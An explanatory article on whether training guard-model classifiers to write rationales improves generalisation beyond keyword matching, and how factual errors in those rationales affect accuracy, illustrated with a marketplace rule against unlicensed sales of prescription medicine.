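# Step-by-step reasoning in classifiers: generalisation beyond keywords and the effect of factual errors

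## How classifiers are trained to reason, and what keyword matching means

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a message, an image or a medical record, and assigns it a label, such as "spam" or "not spam". Many text classifiers now run on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Developers adapt these models by training them on examples that people have labelled. One common type is the guard model, which screens what users send to an AI system and what the system sends back, so that software can block harmful content.

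Because a language model generates text, a developer can train it to write out an argument, called a rationale or chain of thought, as well as a label. A reasoning classifier writes a rationale and then its label, while a label-only classifier gives only the label. Developers hope that a model trained to explain how a rule applies will actually apply it, whereas a label-only model might rely on words that happen to occur with the label. It is not obvious whether this works on unfamiliar inputs, or how much harm is done by the false statements that rationales sometimes contain.

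### A rule, and the word "prescription"

Suppose a marketplace website wants to flag messages in which an unlicensed seller offers a prescription-only medicine for sale. British law has a roughly similar rule. Regulation 214 of *The Human Medicines Regulations 2012* forbids anyone to sell or supply such a medicine except in accordance with a prescription from an "appropriate practitioner", which includes doctors, dentists and some nurses and pharmacists. The website's rule has three conditions: the message must offer something for sale, the item must be a prescription-only medicine, and the seller must have no licence.

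The simplest program for this job flags every message that contains the word "prescription". Its results on four messages are below. A pharmacist wrote the last message, and the other three came from private accounts. Amoxicillin is a common antibiotic.

| Message | Keyword matcher | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| "Is the chemist on Mill Road open on Sunday? I need to collect my prescription." | flag | no flag |
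| "Unopened box of amoxicillin, £15, message me." | no flag | flag |
| "I can sell you amoxicillin without a prescription." | flag | flag |
| "I can't sell you amoxicillin without a prescription." | flag | no flag |

A classifier that followed the rule might write this rationale for the second message:

> The writer asks £15 for a box of amoxicillin, so this is an offer to sell. Amoxicillin is an antibiotic that British pharmacies supply only on prescription. The message comes from a private account and gives no sign of a licence. All three conditions hold. Label: flag.

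The sentence about pharmacies is a decisive step because the label should change if amoxicillin were sold without restriction. Calling amoxicillin a painkiller would be a factual error, but the argument would still hold.

The word "prescription" is a surface cue, meaning a word, phrase or style that correlates with a label but is not what the rule is about. Early guard models relied heavily on such cues. Developers kept lists of forbidden words, and *THINKGUARD* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that these lists blocked harmless text and let subtler harm through.

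Data on real medicine sales show how keyword matching can both raise false alarms and miss cases. Zhang, Kimura and Yoshida (2026), in *Methods for Detecting Suspicious Information From Individual Transactions of Pharmaceutical Products*, collected 7,499 tweets from 2022 with a hashtag that Japanese users often attach to trades in psychotropic medicines, and sorted them by hand. Of the tweets in which their software picked out the hashtag, only 24.56% involved a suspected transaction, so a matcher keyed to it would be wrong about three times in four. Other cues were far more reliable but still of little use. The character for "request" appeared in 83 tweets, 81 of which were suspected transactions, but the collection held 1,709 suspected transactions, so a matcher using that character would find fewer than one in twenty. Sellers also replaced drug names with emojis and substitute characters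 to evade monitoring.

A model that relies on surface cues has often learned a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions, such as real-world use. They fail under distribution shift, when the inputs a model meets differ from those it was trained on. One kind of shift is a new type of harm. *RSafe* (Zheng, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a guard model whose training categories cover harms like violence but leave out intellectual property, and which labels a question about downloading Netflix shows without paying as "safe". In another kind of shift, the harm is familiar but the wording is new. In the medicine example, a model trained on antibiotic sales would face the first kind when people start selling weight-loss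 injections, and the second when sellers replace "amoxicillin" with a pill emoji.

The last two rows of the table are a contrast pair, meaning two inputs with nearly identical wording but different correct labels. A matcher that looks only for "prescription" must give both the same label, so it gets exactly one right. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) turned this into a testing method in which experts make small edits to existing test items that change the correct answer. In adversarial examples, by contrast, the edit changes the model's output but not the correct answer. A model that passes a contrast test may still be wrong elsewhere. The paper treats the score as an upper bound on how well the model's boundary between labels matches the true one near the original item.

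A label-only classifier built on a language model is much more than a word list, and it may well have learned the rule. But training on labels rewards any pattern that yields the right labels. If nearly every sale in the training data included "message me", the model could rely on that phrase and score very well. It could also rely on the phrase and then write a three-sentence rationale about licences and antibiotics, so the presence of a rationale doesn't show that the model applied the rule.

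### Training a model to write rationales

Developers have three main methods, which they often combine. The simplest is supervised training on rationales from a stronger "teacher" model, a form of distillation. The second is preference training, which shows the model a better and a worse output for the same input and shifts probability towards the better one. The third is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own rationales and receives a reward when the final label is right.

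Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) combined the first two in *GuardReasoner*. Their method is a good example because they published the data and most of the settings. They wanted a guard model that gives three labels for each exchange with a chatbot: whether the user's prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal.

The training data came from four existing datasets that had human labels but no reasoning. For each example, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, was given the prompt, the response and the human labels, and was asked to write the reasoning steps that led to those labels. It was told to keep each step as small as possible and the reasoning consistent with the conclusion. This produced 127,544 examples with 460,659 reasoning steps, or about 3.6 steps each. Because GPT-4o was given the labels in advance, it was asked to justify known answers, including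 any that the human annotators had got wrong.

Next came supervised training of three Llama models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Writing X for the instruction and the exchange, R for the rationale and Y for the labels, the training minimises

−log P(R, Y | X) = −log P(R | X) − log P(Y | R, X).

The first term on the right pushes the model to reproduce the teacher's text, and the second pushes it to follow that text with the right labels. The finished 8-billion-parameter model writes about 260 tokens (word fragments) per query, compared with 17 for a label-only version, so the training loss mostly measures how well the model imitates GPT-4o's prose. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) addresses this imbalance with a training loss that weights the parts of the output by importance. Its guard model, ARBITER, also learns from rationales it generated itself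 rather than from a larger teacher's.

The preference stage concentrates on hard examples. Liu and colleagues had the trained model answer each training example several times, with some randomness, and kept the examples on which it was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Three more models, each trained on a different subset of the data, contributed further hard cases. From each case the researchers drew one correct output and one incorrect output, which gave between 14,000 and 23,000 pairs depending on model size. They then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), whose loss for one pair is

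−α log σ( β log [P(good) / P_ref(good)] − β log [P(bad) / P_ref(bad)] ).

P is the probability that the model in training assigns to an output, and P_ref is the probability under a frozen reference model. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly departures from the reference model affect the loss. The loss falls as the good output gains probability relative to the bad one. The weight α ranges from 0.8 to 1.2 and is larger for examples that the model got wrong more often.

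In this stage, a rationale counted as "good" if its label was correct. Nobody checked the reasoning, so a rationale that called amoxicillin a painkiller could still be the preferred one in a pair if it ended in the correct label, "flag".

Reinforcement learning goes further in the same direction. Zheng and colleagues used no teacher at all. Their model receives a list of safety policies and an instruction to reason before answering, and it produces several attempts at each input. Each attempt earns a small reward for following the format and a further reward for the right label:

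reward = α × (format correct) + (1 − α) × (label correct),

where each bracket is 1 or 0, and α here is the share of the reward that goes to format. Say that share is 0.1 and there are three attempts, all in the right format, two with the right label. The rewards are 1, 1 and 0.1, with an average of 0.7. Training compares each attempt with that average, so the two correct attempts score +0.3 and the incorrect one −0.6. It then makes the whole text of the correct attempts more likely, rationale included, and the whole text of the incorrect attempt less likely. A false sentence in a rationale costs nothing unless it tends to bring about a wrong label.

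### Where a rationale can act

A rationale might help a classifier in three different places, and a false sentence does different damage in each.

Written reasoning can act as a training signal. *Distilling Step-by-Step!* (2023) trained small models on two tasks, using one input prefix for predicting the label and another for writing the rationale. The total loss was the label loss plus a weighted rationale loss. After training, users could ask for the label alone. By then, anything the model had learned from the rationales, including any falsehoods, was in its weights. Guard models now use this approach, mostly because writing text takes time. Liu and colleagues measured 36 milliseconds per query for their largest model, against 14 for the label-only version. *DT-Guard* (2026) describes a model with 4 billion parameters that learns from explicit reasoning but outputs only labels in use,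 and that outperforms several guard models twice its size. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) takes a slightly different approach. Its model, CoLaGuard, starts from written rationales and then learns to compress them into internal steps that never appear as words, so it still does some computation before the label, but nobody can read it.

Writing a rationale can also give the model more computation before it produces the label. A language model produces one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next, so a model that has written "British pharmacies supply this only on prescription" can use that sentence when it reaches the label. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) showed this effect by cutting rationales off after every token and reading the label probabilities at that point. For one harmless message, the probability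 of "unsafe" rose from 9% to 99% as the rationale went on. The text, or at least the act of producing it, can therefore change the label probabilities greatly, in this case towards the wrong answer. How much it does so in general is harder to establish. An ordinary language model still has the original message in its input when it produces the label, and nothing in the training forces it to derive the label from the written argument. This differs from the description by Zheng and colleagues, who write their classifier as two functions, one that turns the message into a rationale and one that turns the rationale into a label, which suggests that the label depends on the rationale alone.

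Finally, a rationale can be an explanation for a human reader. ThinkGuard, the guard model of Wen and colleagues, gives its verdict first ("safe" or "unsafe"), then the categories of harm, then a critique that justifies the verdict. Users who want a quick answer can stop reading, or stop generation, after the first word. Because the critique comes after the label, a false sentence in it can mislead the reader but can't change the label. Any gain in accuracy must therefore come from training on critiques, which were written by GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model that had both seen the true labels.

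Wen and colleagues also trained a version that writes the explanation first. With 15,000 training examples, the label-first version had 81.2% accuracy and the explanation-first version 78.1%. With 9,000, the accuracies were 69.9% and 67.2%, though the explanation-first version did slightly better on F1, a measure defined below. These results come from a single dataset, and small differences in them probably don't mean much. Still, they are some evidence against the assumption that a rationale helps only if it is written before the label.

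ThinkGuard's critiques are post-hoc rationales because they justify a label the model has already given. A rationale written before the label can also be post-hoc, if the model had in effect already settled on the label, so putting the rationale first doesn't show that it produced the label. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* notes that guard models' reasoning is often presented as an explanation, generally without any analysis of whether it is faithful to what produced the label. Liu and colleagues tested whether people agreed with GuardReasoner's labels after reading its rationales, but acknowledge that this is a crude proxy for explainability.

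### Measuring a classifier

Accuracy, the share of labels that are right, makes a classifier look better than it is when one label is rare. Zhang and colleagues built a decision tree that used only which words a tweet contained, in effect a keyword matcher learned from data, and tested it on 6,461 tweets from early 2023. Its accuracy was 82%. A program that flagged nothing would have scored 75%, because only 1,625 of the tweets were suspected transactions.

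F1 ignores the easy negatives. The tree flagged 798 tweets and was right about 640, so its precision, the share of flags that are correct, was 0.80. It found those 640 among 1,625 real cases, so its recall, the share of real cases that it caught, was 0.39. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.80 × 0.39 / (0.80 + 0.39) ≈ 0.53.

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low, so high precision cannot make up for missing most of the sales. Studies of guard models usually report F1 for the "harmful" class. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each category, so rare categories count as much as common ones.

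Zhang and colleagues suggest two explanations for the tree's low recall. The one that seems more likely is that they had done little to adjust the cut-off for flagging. The other, that language changed between 2022 and 2023, seems doubtful because the tree ranked suspicious tweets above innocent ones almost as well in 2023 as it had on held-out tweets from 2022. Most classifiers produce a score between 0 and 1, and the cut-off is the score at which someone has chosen to flag a message. Chegini and colleagues get a reasoning classifier's score by letting the model finish its rationale and then comparing the probabilities of "Safe" and "Unsafe" as the next word.

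Recall at 1% false positives is measured with the cut-off set by how many false alarms a service can tolerate. For example, a classifier might receive 10,000 ordinary messages and 200 illegal offers of medicine. With the cut-off at 0.5, it flags 170 of the offers and 800 of the ordinary messages, which is 85% recall with 8% false positives. If the cut-off is raised until no more than 100 ordinary messages are flagged, and 90 of the offers still score above it, recall at 1% false positives is 45%. The stricter figure matters for any service with a lot of harmless traffic, where a false-alarm rate of 8% or 10% would constantly block legitimate users.

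Calibration measures how well a classifier's scores match actual frequencies. If a classifier gives 200 messages a 90% probability of being illegal offers, about 180 of them should be. If only 140 are, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Calibration can get worse without changing recall at a strict cut-off. For example, halving every score would make a well-calibrated classifier underconfident, but the ranking would stay the same, and so would recall if the cut-off were reset to allow the same number of false alarms. Recall suffers when the classifier gives ordinary messages very high scores. If 150 of the 10,000 ordinary messages score 0.99, the cut-off has to go above 0.99 to get the false alarms down to 100, and the classifier misses every real offer that scores below it.

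## What theory predicts about reasoning, shortcuts and accumulating errors

A rationale that a classifier writes from a message alone can't contain evidence about the label that the message lacked. Information theory makes this exact. Let X be the message, R the rationale and Y the correct label. The conditional mutual information I(Y;R|X) measures how much R reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows X, and in this case

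I(Y;R|X) = 0.

The model produces its reasoning R from the input X, perhaps with some random sampling, so R is connected to the true label Y only through X. By the data processing inequality, R therefore cannot add information about Y beyond what X already contains. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) applies this theorem to guard models. *Probe Before You Preach* (2026), which is about diagnosing pupils' misconceptions in algebra, contains a similar result. However long a fixed model reasons about a pupil's answer, the uncertainty about the misconception stays the same until the pupil supplies something new, such as another answer or some working. The marketplace classifier might get new information by looking up the seller in a register of pharmacies.

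The fact that British pharmacies supply amoxicillin only on prescription isn't in the message either, but it comes from the model's weights, so a label-only classifier with the same weights has it too. The equation applies only after training. GuardReasoner's training rationales, for example, could pass on knowledge from GPT-4o that the smaller model lacked.

Na calls the argument "almost definitional" and points out that it concerns information, not computation. For example, the number 7,387 already determines whether it is prime, so writing "7,387 = 83 × 89" adds no information in the sense above. But someone who couldn't factorise the number in their head can now answer at once. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) introduced predictive V-information to measure this. It is the information that X provides about Y to a predictor from a limited family V,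 such as all linear classifiers. By that measure, computation can create usable information, for example by decrypting an intercepted message. The paper calls this "invalidating" the data processing inequality, whereas *Data Checklist* (2024) describes it as making existing information more usable, with no violation. The two descriptions are compatible because the inequality holds for ordinary information but can fail for V-information.

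So the equation leaves room for rationales to help. Whether they do depends partly on how hard the label is to compute without them.

### Which rules need written steps

Nearly all language models are transformers, which pass their input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. Each layer processes all the tokens in parallel, so the number of layers limits how many operations can happen in sequence. A longer message adds parallel work but doesn't raise this limit. Theorists therefore model a single pass as a constant-depth circuit, in a class called TC⁰. A classifier that outputs only a label gets one pass, while a model that writes 200 tokens first gets 200 more, each of which can build on the text so far.

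*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) defines a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any constant-depth circuit can reach on it. It proves that a transformer can't exceed this ceiling, however it was trained, when filler text or a restatement of the question replaces its rationale. One test amounts to tracking an object with 60 possible orientations through a series of rotations. Small transformers that wrote down the orientation after every rotation were always right, even after 128 rotations. With filler in place of the written steps, they scored 1.5% to 1.9%, which is chance. Models that wrote nothing could follow about 8 rotations with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight.

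Some classification rules have a similar nested structure. The marketplace might flag offers of prescription-only medicine unless the seller has a licence, but still flag them if the licence is suspended, unless the suspension is under appeal. Yehudai, Amsel and Bruna (2025), in *Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought*, studied nested questions of this kind, which include all formulas built from "and", "or" and "not". They proved that a transformer with L − 1 layers can answer every question nested up to L levels deep, because each layer can resolve one level. If TC⁰ is smaller than the class NC¹, as is widely believed, no fixed number of layers is enough for every depth. A small fixed model can handle any depth if it writes a number of reasoning tokens proportional to the size of the question.

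Real policies rarely nest exceptions more than a few levels deep, and even small language models have more than a dozen layers, so these results don't prove that an ordinary policy needs a rationale. They also don't prove that a classifier can do without one, because the input in the construction by Yehudai and colleagues states which part of the question belongs under which. A classifier has to work that out from prose and recall facts about medicines, and both tasks presumably use up layers.

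Another kind of rule depends on a changing situation. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) lists state tracking among the problems that a fixed-depth transformer cannot solve at every length, again under the conjecture. For example, users in a long thread might keep swapping numbered boxes, with the label depending on who ends up with the antibiotics. However, *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) explains that transformers can often avoid the tracking because they can look back over their whole input. If every post names the new holder of the antibiotics, the model only has to find the last such post.

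For routine moderation, He and colleagues expect the ceiling to be one, meaning that a single pass could in principle get everything right and erasing the rationale wouldn't reduce accuracy. They didn't prove this or calculate the ceiling for any moderation policy. Na offers some supporting evidence, finding that a single number computed from a label-only classifier's internal representation ranks a harmful example above a harmless one about 92.6% of the time. Na concludes that the task has no serial structure for a rationale to exploit. That seems too strong, because the misranked pairs could be the ones where exceptions matter, and a surface cue throughout the test data would also make the two classes easy to separate. Na does expect rationales to help with multi-step policies, compositional rules and decisions that require looking something up.

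Training can also fail to find a solution that a single pass could compute. He and colleagues trained models without rationales on a variant of the rotation task whose ceiling is one, meaning that a single pass can solve it perfectly. On sequences of 128 elements, the models reached an accuracy of only one in four because training did not produce the circuit needed. A rationale might therefore help even with a rule that a single pass could compute, because the separate steps are easier to learn. However, a model that learns from rationales but outputs only labels, like DT-Guard, has the same ceiling as any other single-pass model, as does a model that reasons in a fixed number of internal steps.

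### When rewarding the label produces reasoning

Training may also produce a classifier that uses a shortcut instead of the rule. *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* (2026) gives a condition under which this can happen. Let S be a shortcut feature, such as the phrase "message me", and C the feature that the rule is about. Suppose that, on the training data, C gives no information about the reward beyond what S gives, and that S is much easier to learn. Then training on outcomes has a possible solution that encodes S and no further information about C. The theorem shows only that this solution exists. The prediction that training will find it rests on the assumption that S is easier to learn. The condition suggests adding contrast pairs to the training data so that S no longer accounts for the reward.

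Training the model to write its steps doesn't remove the problem. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) describes small models that learned to compute (a − b) × c modulo 38 by first writing the value of a − b. If c is 0, the answer is 0 whatever that value is, and c = 2 and c = 19 also narrow the possible answers. For these values of c, the models relied less on the value of a − b they had written.

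*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves that rewarding only the final answer can produce step-by-step reasoning. The task uses two chains of points of equal length. The model receives a starting point and all the links between neighbouring points, in jumbled order. It then generates points until it reaches the end of either chain, and earns a reward of 1 if that is the end of the chain it started on and 0 otherwise. Under the same conjecture about circuits, no transformer of fixed depth can solve the task in one step for every chain length, but a single layer is enough if the model can generate intermediate steps. The reward doesn't require an orderly method, since a model that moves back and forth along the right chain also eventually reaches the correct end.

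The result depends on c, the share of training examples that are easy. An example is easy if its starting point is within some fixed distance s of the end.

- If c is above zero, then after training time of order n²/(cε²), every step the model takes is a step forward along the chain with probability at least 1 − ε. This holds for any starting point, including ones further from the end than any in training.
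- If every training example starts at least some fixed fraction of the chain away from the end, the model's behaviour stays almost unchanged for a time that grows exponentially with n.

The proof of the second result also helps explain it. An untrained model sometimes jumps between chains. If it starts far from the end, it will almost certainly jump, and after that it is equally likely to finish at either end. The reward therefore gives almost no information about whether its first step was a good one. When the model starts two steps from the end, a forward move often leads straight to the reward. The model learns to move forward there, and the same skill works anywhere on the chain.

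The proof covers a single-layer linear transformer that starts with a slight preference for moving forward and is trained under idealised conditions. It also requires training examples to be either quite easy or quite hard, with none in between, which the researchers think is an artefact of their method. In their experiments, they trained an ordinary 3-billion-parameter language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on systems of equations, rewarding the final answer and the output format. On test problems of complexity 15, the model reached 52.9% accuracy after training only on problems of that complexity. Training on an even mix of complexities 1 to 15 gave 96.2%, and a mix of 1 to 10 gave 91.6%, even though it contained nothing as hard as the test. Training on only very simple problems also failed.

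This is formally a two-label classification task, because each chain has only two possible ends. It differs from content moderation because the chains are random, so no surface cue predicts the answer, and because no single pass can fully solve it. The theorem doesn't cover a guard model that can get most of its reward by relying on the phrase "message me". The result is good evidence that outcome rewards can teach a model to reason when no easier method gets the reward. It also suggests that a marketplace developer should include plenty of messages in the training data that take only one or two steps to classify.

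### From familiar steps to unfamiliar problems

Two papers from late 2026 analyse when a model that has learned individual steps can combine them in new ways. *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari, 2026) treats the two as ends of a spectrum. At the reasoning end, each new token depends only on a short stretch of recent text, which summarises the current state of the problem. The model then needs to learn only the transitions from one short stretch to the next, and can join them into sequences it has never seen. If there are E distinct transitions, the model needs at most E/ε training examples, in expectation, to cover all but a fraction ε of the possible sequences. With 1,000 transitions and ε = 0.05, that is at most 20,000 examples, even if there are billions of sequences. In the family of problems the paper analyses,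 short examples are enough to cover every transition, so a model trained on them can also solve longer problems.

The proof assumes that training examples are a uniform random sample of the possible sequences. The transitions also have to be visible in the text. Transformers needed far more examples when tokens were relabelled according to their position, which disguised the same structure.

They then trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to solve equations. Writing out the current equation after every operation gave an accuracy of 0.973. Listing only the operations gave 0.587, hardly better than the 0.564 of a model that wrote no reasoning. The difference doesn't seem to be due to length. In a second task, about what characters in a story believe, rationales that recorded the full situation after each event scored 0.866, while rationales of roughly similar length that only narrated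 the changes scored 0.438. This suggests that a classifier's rationale should record what it has established about each condition of the rule, and that a fluent general discussion of the message may help very little.

The models that reasoned best were also the most fragile. At each step, with probability 0.3, Nadgir and colleagues replaced the model's next operation with a random one, which a careful solver could undo. Under this interference, the model that wrote out every equation got 190 answers right, against 428 for the model that wrote none. The first model tended to carry an error forward from one equation to the next, whereas the second often recovered, apparently because its answer depended only loosely on what it had written. Even without interference, 16.6% of the second model's correct answers followed incorrect reasoning. If classifiers behave the same way, a false statement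 will do the most damage in models whose answers depend most on their rationales.

Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, prove a bound on the error of a whole chain of T steps:

error of the chain ≤ A × (error of step 1 + … + error of step T).

"Error" here means average loss, and A depends on the number of tokens in each step but not on the number of steps. The model need not have seen a complete chain of this kind, as long as its training covered each step. The bound assumes that each intermediate state contains everything the next step needs, and that the model always picks the most probable token. It applies to supervised training on steps, not to reinforcement learning.

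Their experiments used five operations on strings of Greek letters, such as reversing or rotating them. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on three-step problems, with and without the intermediate strings.

| Steps in test problem | Trained with intermediate steps | Trained on answers only |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.3% | 75.9% |
| 5 | 95.7% | 30.2% |
| 7 | 88.9% | 11.0% |
| 9 | 79.3% | 5.1% |

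The gap is large, but in this task each operation changes the input to the next, which is probably not true of most moderation decisions.

The bound also differs greatly between two kinds of unfamiliar input. Written steps should help when a message combines familiar conditions in a new way, such as a suspended licence and a veterinary medicine that training covered only separately. But a step might itself be unfamiliar, for example because the seller uses a new slang term for the drug. A classifier that can't tell what is for sale gains nothing from reasoning correctly about licences. Liang and colleagues extend the bound to this case by adding a penalty for each step, which grows with the difference between training and test data. If the penalties are large, the bound guarantees very little.

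### How errors add up

Suppose a rationale has n steps, each step is right with probability p independently of the others, and the label is right only if every step is. The accuracy is then pⁿ, which for ten steps and p = 0.98 is 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82. Liang and colleagues construct a task that behaves exactly this way, in which a single error makes every later output wrong, to show that errors can add up as fast as their bound allows.

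Classifiers should usually do better than this, for two reasons. Many statements in a rationale have no bearing on the label, and with only two labels, two errors can cancel out. Suppose that only k steps are decisive, that each goes wrong independently with probability e, and that every error flips the label. The label is right when the number of errors is even. If aₖ is the probability of a correct label after k decisive steps, then

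aₖ = (1 − e)aₖ₋₁ + e(1 − aₖ₋₁),

because a correct label survives a correct step and an incorrect one is put right by an error. Starting from a₀ = 1, this gives

aₖ = (1 + (1 − 2e)ᵏ) / 2.

For e = 0.02 and k = 2, the accuracy is about 0.96. The table compares the two formulas at the same error rate of 2% per step.

| Steps that matter | All must be right | Each error flips the label |
|---|---|---|
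| 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| 50 | 0.36 | 0.56 |

For short rationales, cancellation makes almost no difference. A ten-step rationale with two decisive steps does better than the first formula predicts because errors in the other eight don't affect the answer.

These figures are illustrations, and they assume that errors are independent, which is doubtful. A model that wrongly states that amoxicillin is sold without prescription will probably repeat the mistake whenever the point comes up. If all ten steps were always right or wrong together, a ten-step rationale would be entirely correct 98% of the time, not 82%. Models also sometimes correct a mistake in a later step, or carry it forward.

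The second formula also assumes that every decisive error flips the label, which isn't true of the marketplace rule, because all three of its conditions must hold. If the classifier has a 2% chance of misjudging each condition, it flags a real illegal offer only when it gets all three right, which happens 94% of the time. It wrongly flags a message that fails just one condition, such as a licensed pharmacy's advertisement, only if it misjudges that condition and gets the other two right, which happens 1.9% of the time. To flag a message that fails all three, it would have to misjudge all three, which has a probability of 8 in a million. Under a rule like this, factual errors mostly cause missed cases, and the false alarms they do cause are on messages that come close to meeting the rule.

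This arithmetic assumes that the classifier's label depends on the steps it has written. If the label is fixed before the steps are written, as Na's measurements suggest it often is in guard models, the number of errors in the rationale would be a poor guide to how often the label is wrong.

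## The same model trained with and without rationales

GuardReasoner 8B, the largest model that Liu and colleagues trained to write rationales, beats Llama Guard 3, Meta's label-only guard model of the same size, by an average of 20.84 F1 points. This is weak evidence that rationales help, because the two models also differ in their training examples, definitions of harm and training procedures, any of which could explain much of the gap.

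A same-base comparison removes these confounds. A researcher trains one base model twice on the same examples with the same settings, once with rationales and once with labels only. Any difference between the two resulting models comes from the rationales or from chance, and repeating each run with different random seeds shows how much results vary by chance. However, a rationale can add hundreds of tokens to an example, so the two models train on very different amounts of text, and settings that suit one kind of training may not suit the other.

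### A null result on moderation benchmarks

Na trained two versions of Llama-3.2-1B (1.24 billion parameters) on GuardReasoner's training data, one to write the rationale and then the labels, the other to write only the labels. Na trained each version with three seeds and scored it on 13 public test sets, averaging the F1 scores for harmful prompts, harmful responses and refusals. The average was 81.35 with rationales and 81.42 without. The standard deviation between seeds was as high as 0.4 for some models, so the two versions effectively tied.

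T5-base, an older model with 220 million parameters, did worse with rationales, scoring 72.97 compared with 80.02 without them. Na suspects exposure bias, meaning that the model always continues a teacher-written rationale during training but has to continue its own text, including its mistakes, in use. A model this small probably writes poor rationales, and Na treats the result only as supporting evidence.

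ModernBERT-large, an encoder with 395 million parameters, scored highest. An encoder reads the whole input in both directions and outputs scores for the labels, so it can't write a rationale. Trained on the labels alone, this model, which Na calls LeanGuard, reached 82.90, above the released versions of GuardReasoner with 1 billion parameters (82.05) and 3 billion (82.50). Its score shows that a small label-only model can be good enough, but it doesn't show what rationales add, because LeanGuard differs from the Llama models in design and pretraining. Na also states that the null result holds at 3 billion parameters, but trained no label-only version of the 3-billion-parameter model, so that comparison is also between different architectures.

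LeanGuard also performed well when some of its training labels were wrong. Na corrupted a random share of the labels and retrained the encoder. In one run, its score fell from 83.04 with clean labels to 82.16 with 10% corrupted and 80.56 with 30% corrupted. Label-only T5 lost almost twice as much, falling from 80.02 to 75.43. Na didn't test a reasoning model this way, so it remains unknown whether rationales would have reduced or increased the loss. Random errors also do less damage than systematic ones. If annotators had wrongly flagged most messages containing the word "prescription", the encoder would presumably have learned to do the same.

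In an ablation by Liu and colleagues, which removed one component at a time, training on rationales beat a baseline without reasoning by 6.30 F1 points at the 1-billion-parameter size. Na's label-only model, however, came within 0.63 points of the finished GuardReasoner-1B, which had also gone through preference training. The most likely explanation is that Liu and colleagues' label-only baseline was much weaker than Na's. A weak baseline exaggerates the benefit of adding rationales, so Na's figure is probably the better guide, but nobody seems to have traced the cause of the disagreement.

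Na's result has several limits of its own:

- A model with 1.24 billion parameters is small, and a larger one might write rationales that are worth having.
- Training lasted one epoch, meaning one pass through the data. A longer schedule raised the encoder's score to 83.37, so one pass hadn't exhausted the data, and a model that has to imitate long passages of prose may need more passes than one that learns a few label words.
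- Na trained the Llama models with LoRA adapters, which freeze the original weights and train a small set of added ones. Adapters can interact badly with reasoning. In *GRADE* (2026), which evaluates AI tutors, switching on a model's thinking mode after adapter training cut one score from 0.72 to 0.22, because the model left its reasoning empty and wrote out solutions to maths problems in place of labels. It recovered with more varied training data. Nothing so drastic happened to Na's Llama model, but a milder version of the problem could hide a benefit.
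- The benchmarks may be too easy. An encoder that read only the first 512 tokens of each input already matched GuardReasoner-1B, which suggests that most test items are short or show their harmful content early.

Na accepts the last point and leaves open whether moderation doesn't need reasoning or the current tests simply fail to reward it.

### Larger models and custom policies

The best case for rationales in moderation comes from *Safety Through Reasoning* (Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien, 2025). The three Nvidia researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, more than six times the size of Na's Llama model, for five epochs on WildGuardMix, a large moderation dataset. DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter reasoning model, was given the correct labels and wrote the rationales. The researchers read 100 rationales and found that many were repetitive or rambling, or mentioned the labels they were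 supposed to derive, so they built filters to detect such rationales and regenerate them.

They tested the models on standard moderation benchmarks and on two sets of custom policies, which the models read as part of their input. One set, DynaGuardrail, includes bans on financial and tax advice. The other, CoSApien, describes settings where the usual rules don't apply, such as a game that permits slurs or legal work that needs graphic descriptions of violence. The table gives average F1 for the harmful class, on a scale of 0 to 100.

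| Training data for Llama-3.1-8B | Writes a rationale in use? | Standard benchmarks | Custom policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examples, labels only | No | 83.2 | 84.5 |
| All examples, with rationales | Yes | 84.1 | 87.8 |
| 5,000 examples, with rationales | Yes | 84.2 | 87.1 |
| 500 examples, with rationales, 50 epochs | Yes | 82.8 | 86.4 |
| One-sentence rationales | Yes | 84.1 | 85.4 |
| Half with rationales, half without | Yes | 84.6 | 86.8 |
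| Half with rationales, half without | No | 84.7 | 85.5 |

Rationales raised the average score on the standard benchmarks by 0.9 points. This is a small effect, given that scores had a standard deviation of 0.5 when Sreedhar and colleagues trained on four different random samples of 5,000 examples. They don't report repeated training runs for the two models compared here. Some individual benchmarks changed much more than the average. F1 rose from 72.4 to 79.3 on OpenAI Moderation and from 87.9 to 93.8 on responses from XSTest, a benchmark that pairs unsafe prompts with safe ones that look alarming, but fell from 81.2 to 77.0 on responses from Aegis 2.0. The XSTest gain is the most relevant to keyword matching, since a classifier that reacts to alarming words should do badly on that benchmark.

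The gain on custom policies was 3.3 points, nearly all of it from CoSApien, where F1 rose from 81.8 to 88.2. On DynaGuardrail it rose by only half a point. This fits Na's expectation that rationales should help more with complicated policies than with routine moderation. A model trained only on labels can learn one fixed definition of harm, but that doesn't help when the input contains a different one. Writing out how the new definition applies may keep the model from falling back on the old one.

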